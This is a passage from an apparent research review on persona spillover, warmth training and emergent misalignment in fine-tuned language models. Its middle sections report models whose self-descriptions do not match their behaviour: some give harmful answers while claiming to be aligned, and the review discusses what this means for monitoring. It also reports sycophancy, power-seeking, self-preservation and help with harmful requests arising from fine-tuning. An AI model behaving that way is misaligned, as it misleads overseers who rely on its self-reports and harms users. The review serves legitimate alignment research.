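The agreement between models suggests that much of the spillover is systematic. But some of it may come from the shared training examples, because an answer written to show one trait also shows traces of others. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on other models' answers that were not written to show any particular trait. Llama moved towards the character of the model that wrote the answers when that model was Qwen3-8B (a correlation of 0.90) or GPT-4.1-mini (0.71), but the correlation was no better than chance for Nemotron.

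The prediction from human psychology did better, at 0.41, on the pairs of traits that correlate most strongly in people. Claude made this prediction by turning published findings about people into a full matrix, so a better reading of the same research might have scored higher.

Human correlations are also limited as predictors of spillover, because a correlation is the same in both directions, while spillover often depends on which trait is trained. Fine-tuning for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly as predicted. Fine-tuning for narcissism should have lowered honesty-humility by a similar amount, but lowered it by only 0.08. The model trained for narcissism still scored as sincere and modest on the test, an odd combination in a person.

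Hunter and colleagues also asked Claude for forecasts based on particular theories, including persona selection, overlapping directions and shallow changes of style. These forecasts correlated with the results at about 0.21 to 0.35, and none was clearly better than the forecasts Claude made without a theory. This is a weak test of the theories because Claude saw the definitions, questions and scoring rules but not the models' activations. For the forecast based on overlapping directions, it had to guess which directions overlap.

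Their qualified support for persona selection rests mainly on the partial resemblance to human personality. They count the differences between methods as evidence against the theory. If raising a trait simply selected a character who has it, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning should produce similar side effects, but the correlation between those effects was only 0.42. A defender could reply that the two methods select different characters who share the trait, but would then need to say which character each method selects.

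The researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so chance may explain some individual results. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, did all the main scoring, but a second judge ranked a sample of 1,200 answers similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. The experiment didn't test steering, so it can't show whether a steering vector for the same trait would have the same side effects.

### Three clusters of traits

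To find out which traits rise and fall together, Hunter and colleagues treated each successful run like a person who had taken a personality test. This gave 73 to 89 "people" for each original model. They then analyzed 19 of the 24 traits using factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scales that could explain the correlations between many traits. A trait's loading on a scale, from −1 to 1, shows how closely the two go together.

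Three clusters appeared in all three models:

| Cluster | Traits with high loadings | Traits that move the other way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grandiosity | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk-taking (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) | None |
| Kindness | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), caring about animals (0.59) | Punitiveness (−0.68), spitefulness (−0.44), neuroticism (−0.43) |
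| Principle | Honesty-humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) | None |

The cluster names here are descriptive labels for these loadings.

To check that a cluster was the same in different models, the researchers used Tucker's congruence coefficient. If x and y are the lists of loadings from two models, the coefficient is

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

φ is the cosine similarity of the two lists of loadings. If three traits have loadings of (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) in one model and (0.8, 0.9, 0.2) in another, then φ = 1.46 / 1.47 = 0.99, so the factor is nearly identical in both. If the second model's loadings were (0.1, 0.2, 0.9), φ would be only 0.30. By convention, two factors count as the same when φ is at least 0.85. All three clusters reached at least 0.92 in every model, while shuffled data reached 0.58 or more only 5% of the time.

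Surprisingly, sycophancy clusters with narcissism and power-seeking rather than with agreeableness, even though flattery can seem like kindness or a wish to avoid conflict. Cooperation is also in a different cluster from agreeableness, although in people cooperativeness is part of being agreeable.

The three clusters account for only about half of the variation in the traits. They also depend on combining the four methods. The fine-tuning runs alone (14 to 18 per model) supported only one or two clusters.

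### Cooperation, neutral data and drift

Fine-tuning for cooperation had some of the most puzzling side effects, including four that are the opposite of what human psychology predicts. Averaged over the three models, it lowered agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52 each, and raised punitiveness by 0.62. It also raised willingness to help with harmful requests, such as sabotaging or taking revenge on someone, by 0.84.

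Other harmless-sounding traits had similar effects. Fine-tuning models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, and fine-tuning for virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express, raised spitefulness by 0.56.

These changes may have less to do with the target trait than they seem to. Hunter and colleagues trained three more copies of each model on neutral data, with the same kind of questions and answers but no trait to learn. In Qwen3.5-9B, this alone shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. They also calculated each trait's drift, which is its average spillover from fine-tuning on all the other traits. For Qwen3.5-9B, the results included:

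| Trait | Drift | Change after neutral training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Helping with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Fine-tuning Qwen on almost anything made its responses less caring toward the user and made it more likely to help with harmful requests. Two of the strange effects of cooperation training were in the same direction, and training on another trait would probably have produced some of those strange effects too. Drift alone predicted the spillover from fine-tuning as well as prompting the model for the trait did, with a correlation of 0.58.

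However, drift isn't a neutral baseline. Many of the 24 traits are undesirable, including narcissism, spitefulness and power-seeking, so averaging over them may build in a shift towards a worse character. This could be why the drift figures are so much larger than the 0.34 correlation between spillover and the changes after neutral training.

Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards its base model. Across the 24 traits, the drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the finished assistant, and 0.72 after controlling for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. One explanation is that any further training partly undoes the post-training that made the model a caring assistant. If so, fine-tuning for cooperation makes the model more cooperative but also weakens its assistant character, and the two changes need not form a coherent persona. The evidence for this direction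 of drift comes only from Qwen3.5-9B.

Fine-tuning on different traits also shifts a model's activations in a partly shared direction. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 traits, one at a time, and measured how its activations on 50 neutral prompts changed. Every pair of shifts had a positive cosine similarity, even when the traits were opposites in behaviour. One shared direction accounted for about half the length of each shift. After the researchers removed it, the shifts for opposite traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs. In steering, by contrast, changing the sign of α always reverses the direction.

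Fine-tuning can also shift a model's character when the aim is just to produce answers people prefer. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that this kind of training raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking by 0.63 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The answers also became longer and slightly less opinionated.

### Adapters for single traits

Low-rank adaptation trains a set of extra weights, called an adapter, that can adjust a single trait. In 2026, researchers trained ten adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to raise and one to lower each of the Big Five traits. Each adapter changed its target trait the most, but none left the other four entirely unchanged.

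In the first stage of training, a teacher model wrote two answers to each question, one that fitted the desired trait and one that didn't, and Llama learned to prefer the one that fitted. In the second, Llama trained on its own reflections about having the trait, so the adapters taught it to describe itself as having the trait as well as to act that way. Each character's written description also said that the character did not vary on the other four traits.

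Because an adapter is just a set of numbers to add to the original weights, a researcher can scale it or combine it with another:

W′ = W + aΔW₁ + bΔW₂

Here W is a matrix of the model's original weights, ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the changes from two adapters, and a and b set the adapters' strengths. A negative value reverses an adapter, so the one that raises neuroticism can also lower it. When the researchers combined an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion, each of these two traits ended up close to the level its own adapter had produced alone. The other three traits were harder to predict. As with steering, high strengths damaged the model's abilities.

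The adapters that raised and lowered a trait pointed in opposite directions in weight space, unlike the activation movements in Hunter and colleagues' experiment. The training method may explain the difference. When the same teacher writes both answers, its general style appears in each, so a model trained to prefer one over the other learns less of that style. Subtracting paired answers likewise reduces the shared style in a steering vector. An earlier version of the training, in which Llama wrote the rejected answers, separated the traits less cleanly.

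A control adapter, whose description told the model not to vary on any of the five traits, showed that the training still had effects of its own. When a user wrongly objected to a correct answer, this adapter changed how often Llama apologised by almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. A researcher who had tested only the agreeableness adapter would have attributed the whole change to agreeableness.

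Lowering agreeableness made Llama more likely to help with harmful requests. Raising it made the model less likely to do so, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Adding the adapter for high conscientiousness kept much of the benefit with few extra refusals. These effects fit a kind and careful character. They differ from the effects of cooperation training, perhaps because the description of agreeableness included altruism as well as trust and compliance. The researchers fully tested the adapters' behaviour only in this 8-billion-parameter model, although they trained versions for models with up to 32 billion parameters.

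### Training for warmth

Warmth is close to agreeableness, and developers often want more of it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. The training examples came from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote the answers to be warmer, under instructions not to change the meaning or the facts.

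The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on four sets of questions, which covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The increase in error rate averaged 7.4 percentage points on plain questions and reached 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

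These results partly fit a recognisable character. Warm people sometimes soften the truth, especially for someone who is sad or holds a mistaken belief. But the error rate also rose by 4.9 points on trivia questions, and kindness doesn't explain that increase, because an accurate answer would hurt nobody's feelings.

Most of the models' other abilities and safeguards stayed the same. They refused harmful requests about as often as before, and only the smallest model did noticeably worse on the MMLU knowledge test. To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the larger models on the same conversations, but with cold, concise answers. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so warmth seemed to be the cause.

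Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on either warm rewrites or the original answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, training on the original answers lowered accuracy as much as training on the warm ones, or slightly more. Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with both. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the decline to a mismatch between the long conversations in training and the short factual questions in the tests.

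The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and tested only small models, and in the earlier experiment the smallest model was the one that lost general knowledge. Shi and colleagues' control used ChatGPT's original text instead of a rewrite, so it changed the writer as well as the tone. Hunter and colleagues' results with different writers suggest that the change of writer could matter. The cold control kept the writer the same, but concise answers may themselves improve accuracy, which would make warmth look worse by comparison.

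Shi and colleagues' next experiment gives some support to the original claim. They made a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, and trained the same models on two versions of it. One was warm throughout, while the other matched the tone to the subject, with direct answers for mathematics, firm ones where a user might want agreement, and warm ones for emotional support. Most factual scores now held up in both versions, but honesty on the MASK test, which puts models under pressure to lie, did not:

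| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to the subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Honesty fell in all three models after uniformly warm training, and fell less or rose when the tone varied. The firm examples may explain part of the advantage of varied tone, because they taught the models to resist users. But mismatched data can't be the whole reason that warm models are less reliable. Some of the factual errors probably come from fine-tuning in general, while the loss of honesty has more to do with uniform warmth.

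The training examples also affect whether warmth weakens safety. In Cheung and Yang (2026), *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, training on ordinary warm rewrites made two of four small models easier to persuade to answer harmful requests. The researchers then rewrote the users' messages to be more disagreeable and the answers to be warm but calming. Models trained on these conversations gave fewer harmful answers and were still warmer than the original models. When only the users' messages were changed, the models became safer but lost the extra warmth.

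Cheung and Yang suggest that ordinary training examples teach warmth and compliance together, and that examples of warmth towards difficult people separate the two. Their measurements of the warmth and compliance directions inside the models offer only tentative support. The safety test counted any reply without a recognisable refusal as harmful, so models may have scored better partly because their replies were worded as refusals. If the explanation is right, two models can learn the same trait and end up with different characters, because one was trained only on examples where kind people agree and the other also on examples where they hold firm.

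## Does a fine-tuned model describe itself as it behaves?

Models that learn similarly harmful behaviour can give opposite accounts of themselves. After fine-tuning on narrow sets of harmful examples, some models describe themselves as harmful. Weckauff and colleagues call these "coherent-persona" models. Others, which they call "inverted-persona" models, describe themselves as careful assistants and disown their harmful answers. In their experiments, the subject of the training examples determined which kind a model became.

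### Choosing between two descriptions

Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, each on harmful examples from a different area. They asked each copy 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice, and had GPT-4o mini score the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). They counted answers that scored above 3 as harmful.

To test self-report, the researchers showed each model descriptions of two AI systems and asked which one it resembled more. In one example, the aligned system put safety first and challenged stereotypes, while the misaligned system considered gender equality unnecessary. The researchers presented each of the 150 choices ten times and varied which description came first.

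The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned description 96 to 100% of the time. They gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to 87 to 93% of the questions. The models trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice chose the aligned description every time, although they gave harmful answers to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions, respectively. The security model gave harmful answers to more questions than any of the models that chose the misaligned description.

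Training changed how the three inverted models rated themselves, but not enough to change which of the two descriptions they chose. The researchers had the models rate themselves in four ways: picking a label, giving a number, agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, and answering an unrelated question in one of two languages that stood for "aligned" and "misaligned". On a combined scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the original model scored 0.04 and the inverted models scored between 0.28 and 0.41.

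### Claiming and disowning answers

In another test, each model was given one of its own answers and an alternative, and had to pick the one it would be more likely to give. The original Qwen model wrote the alternatives, with instructions to match the length and style but reverse the harmfulness, so each pair had one harmful answer and one harmless one.

The financial model claimed 99% of its harmful answers as its own, the sports model 93% and the medical model 88%, but all three claimed their harmless answers no more often than chance. The insecure-code model claimed 97% of its harmless answers and only 14% of its harmful ones.

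A model could make these choices without recognising its own writing. The insecure-code model picked the harmless answer as its own 97% of the time when it had written that answer and 86% of the time when it had written the harmful one. It seems to have picked whichever answer a well-behaved assistant would give. The test is therefore good evidence about a model's self-image, but weak evidence that the model can identify its own work.

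Weckauff and colleagues repeated both tests with Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Claimed its harmful answers | Claimed its harmless answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky financial advice | 95% | 90% | 59% |
| Extreme sports advice | 81% | 81% | 59% |
| Bad medical advice | 76% | 67% | 57% |
| Legal advice | 14% | 41% | 65% |
| Security advice | 10% | 30% | 71% |
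| Insecure code | 1% | 25% | 88% |

The same three subjects produced coherent personas, which makes it less likely that the split is specific to Qwen. However, the Llama models differ in degree, so "coherent" and "inverted" may be two ends of a scale. The first three figures for harmless answers are unreliable, because those models each gave only about six to eight harmless answers in this test.

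It is not clear what separates the two groups of training data. An inverted model may have learned the character of a liar, who would claim to be trustworthy. But a careful liar wouldn't openly endorse stereotypes, and would have no reason to rate itself as more misaligned than before. Steering such a model towards honesty would test this idea, because a liar made more honest should start choosing the misaligned description.

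### Harm that comes and goes

Every fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to more questions when judged by its worst answer in ten tries than when judged by a single try. Each model therefore answered some questions harmfully on some tries and harmlessly on others. This inconsistency is separate from the mismatch between behavior and self-report.

It also affects how wrong a self-description is. If a question has probability p of drawing a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one in ten tries is

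1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

With p = 10%, this is 65%, the same as the insecure-code model's figure. That model may therefore usually answer harmlessly, in which case it might reasonably describe itself as more like the aligned system. This defence is weaker for the security model, which must have given harmful answers at least 30% of the time on average to reach 97%. An accurate self-description would be "I often give harmful advice, but not always", and neither option matched that.

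*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) measured a related instability in the characters that models play. Four large models answered a moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters, ten times per question. The paper's measure of repeatability fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, but also by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. Much of the instability therefore comes from fine-tuning itself.

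Large reversals were more specific to the harmful training. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's ratings for the same character and question differed by at least 4 points on a 0-to-5 scale in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two after training on secure code and none before fine-tuning. A prompt assigned these roles, so the result is only indirect evidence about the model's own persona.

### Why score prediction settles little

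Weckauff and colleagues also asked the models to predict the harmfulness score of their answers, before writing them or after seeing them. If a model can describe its own behaviour accurately, its predicted scores should distinguish the questions it would answer harmfully from the others.

All the models overestimated the scores of their harmless answers and underestimated those of their harmful ones. Always guessing 3 would produce the same pattern, with an error of +2 on an answer that scored 1 and −2 on one that scored 5. The coherent and inverted models made similar errors, and seeing the answer first helped only modestly. They made the same kind of error when rating other models' answers. The fine-tuned models may simply be poor judges of harm, so their errors are weak evidence about their self-knowledge.

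### Separate directions for behaviour and self-report

To look for an explanation inside the models, the researchers used the contrast method to find two directions in each one. One separated the model's harmful answers from its harmless ones, and the other separated its ratings of itself as misaligned from its ratings of itself as aligned. The cosine similarity between the two directions was close to zero in every model. A classifier trained to detect harmful answers from activations couldn't reliably predict how a model would rate itself, and one trained to predict self-ratings couldn't reliably detect harmful answers. These results fit the idea that training can change behaviour without changing self-report.

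But the angle can't explain why some models are inverted, because the two directions were nearly perpendicular in the coherent models too. It is also weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular by default when activations contain thousands of numbers, and these two came from texts as different as answers to provocative questions and short self-ratings.

An experiment by Weckauff and colleagues gives more direct evidence that a model's self-description and behavior can change separately. They trained models first on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, then on harmful financial, medical or sports advice. These models described themselves as more misaligned than models given only the harmful training, but gave harmful answers about as often.

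### When self-reports follow behaviour

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff reached a more favourable conclusion about self-reports in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. Harmfulness and self-assessment both started near zero, and these are the averages after each stage, on a scale from 0 to 1:

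| Model | Harmfulness of its worst answers | Self-assessed harmfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then retrained on correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then retrained on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code rated themselves at 0.36, which is within the range of Qwen's inverted models. Self-ratings can therefore rise with harmfulness across a set of models, even if some would still choose the aligned description when given only two options.

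The correlation of 0.79 between harmfulness and self-assessment was measured across 15 models, so it can be high even if some models' self-ratings understate their harmfulness. The retrained trivia models' ratings did so by a wide margin. The full-size model's behaviour returned almost to normal, but the two smaller models remained harmful after their self-ratings had recovered, so those ratings made the retraining look more effective than it was.

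### Models that lose track of who they are

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, doubt that harmful fine-tuning creates a coherent persona. They asked fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B "Who are you?" 100 times each, then counted the distinct kinds of answer and how many answers named the right model or developer. The original models gave one or two kinds of answer, while most of the fine-tuned models gave many more and often got their identity wrong.

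They also tested whether a model could distinguish its own summary of a news article from one by Claude. After harmful fine-tuning, accuracy fell to about chance in every case but one. The summaries were ordinary text, so a model couldn't use harmfulness as a clue. The models at chance included versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained on risky financial advice and bad medical advice, the same model and subjects for which Weckauff and colleagues found coherent personas. A model can therefore consistently identify with harmful answers without being able to recognise its own writing.

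GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was a partial exception. It could no longer recognise its own summaries, but it still named itself correctly. Its identity became unstable, however, when the researchers told it to reply in a Python string, a format closer to its training data.

Tagade and colleagues also found evidence that a weakened identity contributes to harmful behaviour. They trained Qwen and Seed to identify their own summaries, using random labels for which summary was theirs. Combining this training with harmful fine-tuning, in either order, made the models more misaligned than harmful fine-tuning alone. However, wrong labels may also teach a model to give false answers, so weakened identity may not be the only cause.

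Their reading and the coherent-persona reading can both be partly right. A character can have stable values and still be confused about its name, as a person with amnesia might be. It is reasonable to call such a model coherent in its attitude to harm, but less reasonable to call its whole persona coherent.

### Self-knowledge or the persona speaking?

An accurate self-report doesn't require self-knowledge. An actor who plays a villain can say "I am cruel" because the part calls for it, without examining what the villain has done. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that coherent models may do something similar. If training selects a malicious character, the model can answer questions about its values as that character would.

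Models can describe themselves in ways that fit a character but not the facts. *The Persona Selection Model* reports that a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to describe themselves as harmful without introspecting.

This possibility matters for monitoring, though it doesn't count against a persona's coherence. If the character produces the model's self-report, the report should be reliable only while that character also controls the behaviour. The inverted models and the smaller retrained ones show that a model's self-report can fail to match its behaviour.

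A fine-tuned model may answer narrow questions about itself more accurately than broad ones. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write insecure code and asked it whether its code was secure. About 85% of its answers correctly described the learned behaviour. Such a model could know that its code is insecure and still misjudge its character by considering itself well aligned.

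### Would a steered model describe itself accurately?

No published experiment appears to have run the two-description or answer-claiming test on a model steered by adding a vector. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, measuring how the same vector affected both self-report and behaviour. They steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from risk. The steered models answered two questionnaires and made choices in two gambling tasks, such as how many cards to turn over when some carry a loss.

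What a vector changed depended on how the researchers had built it:

- **From descriptions of a personality:** these vectors changed self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but behaviour in none of 40.
- **From the model's own choices in a task:** these changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, but had only weak and inconsistent effects on self-reports.
- **From instructions to take or avoid risks in a task:** these often changed both, but kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour after the researchers removed directions for superficial cues, such as choosing larger quantities.

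The vectors built from choices kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other task, so they may not represent a general taste for risk. Part of the mismatch may come from comparing a description of a broad trait with a habit specific to one game.

Kocielnik and colleagues could also create agreement or contradiction deliberately by combining a behaviour vector, B, with a self-report vector, S:

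v = (1 − β)B + βS, or v = (1 − β)B − βS

They then rescaled the result to length 1. Here β sets the share of the self-report vector. The first version made reported and actual risk-taking move together in 91% of cases. The second made them move in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Steering can therefore deliberately produce something like an inverted persona, at least for risk.

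Other experiments suggest that a single vector can change behaviour and self-report together. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices often amounted to adding a constant vector. A vector trained directly on such choices also made the model describe itself as risky or safe. Bozoukov and colleagues also used one vector to reproduce their fine-tuned model's reports about insecure code. These vectors came from training on many examples, which may explain why they affected self-reports more than the vectors Kocielnik and colleagues built from choices in one task.

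The effect isn't general, though. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), adding a vector for a trained behaviour made a model more likely to name that behaviour in one case, involving German cities, but not in two others.

Researchers already have ways to make a model harmful by steering. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, raised misalignment to as much as 62% in previously aligned models by steering single internal features. If someone gave such a model Weckauff and colleagues' tests, the three accounts of steering would predict different results:

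| Account | Description the steered model chooses | Answers it claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona selection | The misaligned one, because a harmful character is describing itself | Mostly the harmful ones |
| Separate dials | The aligned one, unless the vector also affects self-assessment | Mostly the harmless ones |
| Shallow features | The one whose tone matches the vector | Those whose tone matches the vector |

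Kocielnik and colleagues' results best fit the separate-dials explanation, while the results from trained vectors give some support to persona selection. Neither set of experiments rules out shallow features. Ruling them out would require self-descriptions that separate tone from conduct, such as a polite AI that gives dangerous advice and a blunt AI that gives safe advice. A model with a harmful persona should choose the first description, even if steering has made its own answers blunt.

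## Which holds together better, a steered model or a fine-tuned one?

When researchers have used both methods on the same models, fine-tuning has usually produced more natural answers and a character that is harder to dislodge. But the comparisons were rarely even. In the broadest one, the fine-tuned models had far more training material than the steering vectors. Steering also made writing and self-reports match more closely than fine-tuning did in one model.

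### How character training works

AI companies use "character training" to shape an assistant's personality, but they have not published the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built an open version and compared it with steering and system prompts. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B each 11 personas, such as sarcastic, remorseful, loving and a "misaligned" one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. The single-trait adapters described earlier came from a modified version of this training, which has three stages:

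1. **Constitution.** The researchers write about ten statements in the first person. One for the humorous persona is "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. **Distillation.** A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts in the constitution's character, and the model learns to prefer those answers to its own.
3. **Introspection.** The model trains on its own texts: 10,000 reflections on its character, such as diary entries and biographies, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself.

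The last stage lets the model add details that the constitution doesn't contain. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

To see how training changed the whole personality, Maiya and colleagues offered each model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge then inferred the chosen trait from the model's answer. After 25,000 answers, they could rank about 150 traits by how readily the model adopted them. Training lowered the ranking of traits opposed to the intended character, although the constitutions described only desired behaviour. It also made different models more alike. Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87.

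This is good evidence that character training changes a persona as a whole. The researchers used this test only to measure the effect of training, so the result isn't evidence that steering fails to do the same.

### Instructions to stop role-playing

The researchers then tried to make the models drop their characters. They gave them 500 prompts, each followed by one of eight instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." They checked whether the character still showed, using a classifier trained to tell the 11 personas apart.

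Models given a character by a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Character training had the highest average score.

System prompts were at a disadvantage in this test because one instruction can cancel another, while a steering vector or a change to the weights stays in place whatever the user writes. Some of the eight instructions were also reasonable requests, such as "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style". A witty person can write a plain letter when asked, so a model that stays sarcastic after such a request has a persistent trait but not necessarily a more coherent persona.

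In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in its usual manner, the user said "Tell me more", and a fine-tuned model continued. The score here is F1, which reaches 1 when the classifier identifies every persona correctly:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

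Maiya and colleagues did not include steered models in this test, but they found that models fine-tuned only on the teacher's answers reverted to the assistant's manner more often than models also trained on their own reflections. How a steered model compares with a fine-tuned one therefore depends heavily on the fine-tuned model's training data.

### Fluency and realism

The researchers also had GLM 4.5 Air compare pairs of answers and pick the more "coherent" one, given the intended character. This is closer to fluency than to the coherence of a persona. They kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. The fully trained models won by these margins:

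| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Distillation only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

GLM 4.5 Air was both the judge and the teacher, so it may have favored answers that resembled its own. This bias can't easily explain the last row, because both sets of models learned from GLM, but it could have widened the gap between the fine-tuned and steered models. The judge probably penalized exaggeration as well as broken text. Prompted models normally write readable answers, yet the prompted Llama and Qwen models lost about as often as the steered ones, or more often.

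The steered models may have been steered too hard. In one example, a user tells the sarcastic Llama that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money. The fine-tuned version offers to put on its "surprised face", then says it has no face. The steered version replies partly in capitals and strings dozens of words together with hyphens, much like the text other researchers saw when they steered too strongly.

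Maiya and colleagues set the steering strength for each model by hand, at 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma, and they consider the need for this tuning a drawback of steering. The best strength also varies between traits, so using one value per model for all 11 personas probably made the steering too strong for some and too weak for others. They also steered about three quarters of each model's layers at once, which can damage the text more than steering a few.

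They also argue that trained characters are more realistic, but they base this on examples rather than ratings. When a user complained about her husband, the misaligned Llama asked which parts of the marriage felt "suffocating" and gently questioned whether it was worth continuing. An emergently misaligned GPT-4o had suggested hiring a hitman. Llama's malice is more believable, but GPT-4o had also been fine-tuned, so the contrast is between two sets of training examples and doesn't count against steering.

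### Emotions and self-reports

Steering fared better than fine-tuning in some of the experiments in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning as ways to give four models an emotion, such as anger or joy. It measured the emotion in the model's writing, for instance when it recalled a memory or continued an ambiguous story, and the emotion it picked from a list when asked how it felt. In a coherent persona, the two should agree.

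A steered model can write fluently but rarely name the emotion it expresses. Adding one vector at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B produced the intended emotion in 72.7% of the writing, with a fluency score of 4.5 out of 5, but the model named that emotion only 1.7% of the time.

The results depended heavily on which layers the researchers steered. With one kind of vector from one set of examples, steering every layer produced the intended emotion in about 70% of the writing, but fluency was only 1.6. Steering only layers 16 and 17 produced the emotion in 74.5% of the writing, and fluency was 4.3. Maiya and colleagues steered most of the same model's layers, which is a reason to doubt that they got the best results steering can give.

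The table below compares fine-tuning with steering of two middle layers. The steering rows use the strongest reported setting at which fluency was still about 4, and the fine-tuning rows use 2,048 training steps.

| Model | Method | Emotion in writing | Emotion in self-report | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
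| Llama-3.1-70B | Steering | 39.1% | 0.0% | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Fine-tuning | 62.3% | 42.5% | 4.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Steering | 47.5% | 11.4% | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Fine-tuning | 80.3% | 78.8% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Steering | 32.8% | 22.9% | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuning | 82.0% | 46.2% | 4.4 |

In the smaller Llama, steering changed the model's writing and self-report together, while the fine-tuned model wrote with the right emotion but often reported a different one. In the other three models, fine-tuning did better on both measures. Stronger steering raised the scores in those models but lowered fluency to between 2.5 and 2.7.

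The vectors in the table also came from different material, user-written text labelled by emotion, while fine-tuning used everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone. Training a model to rewrite sentences this way may teach it how anger sounds without teaching it to say that it is angry, which could partly explain why the fine-tuned models' self-reports were weaker.

Prompts that contained examples did better than either method at these settings. With these prompts, all four models named the intended emotion every time and showed it in 87 to 94% of their writing, though fluency dropped below 4 in three of them.

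### Questionnaires and open answers

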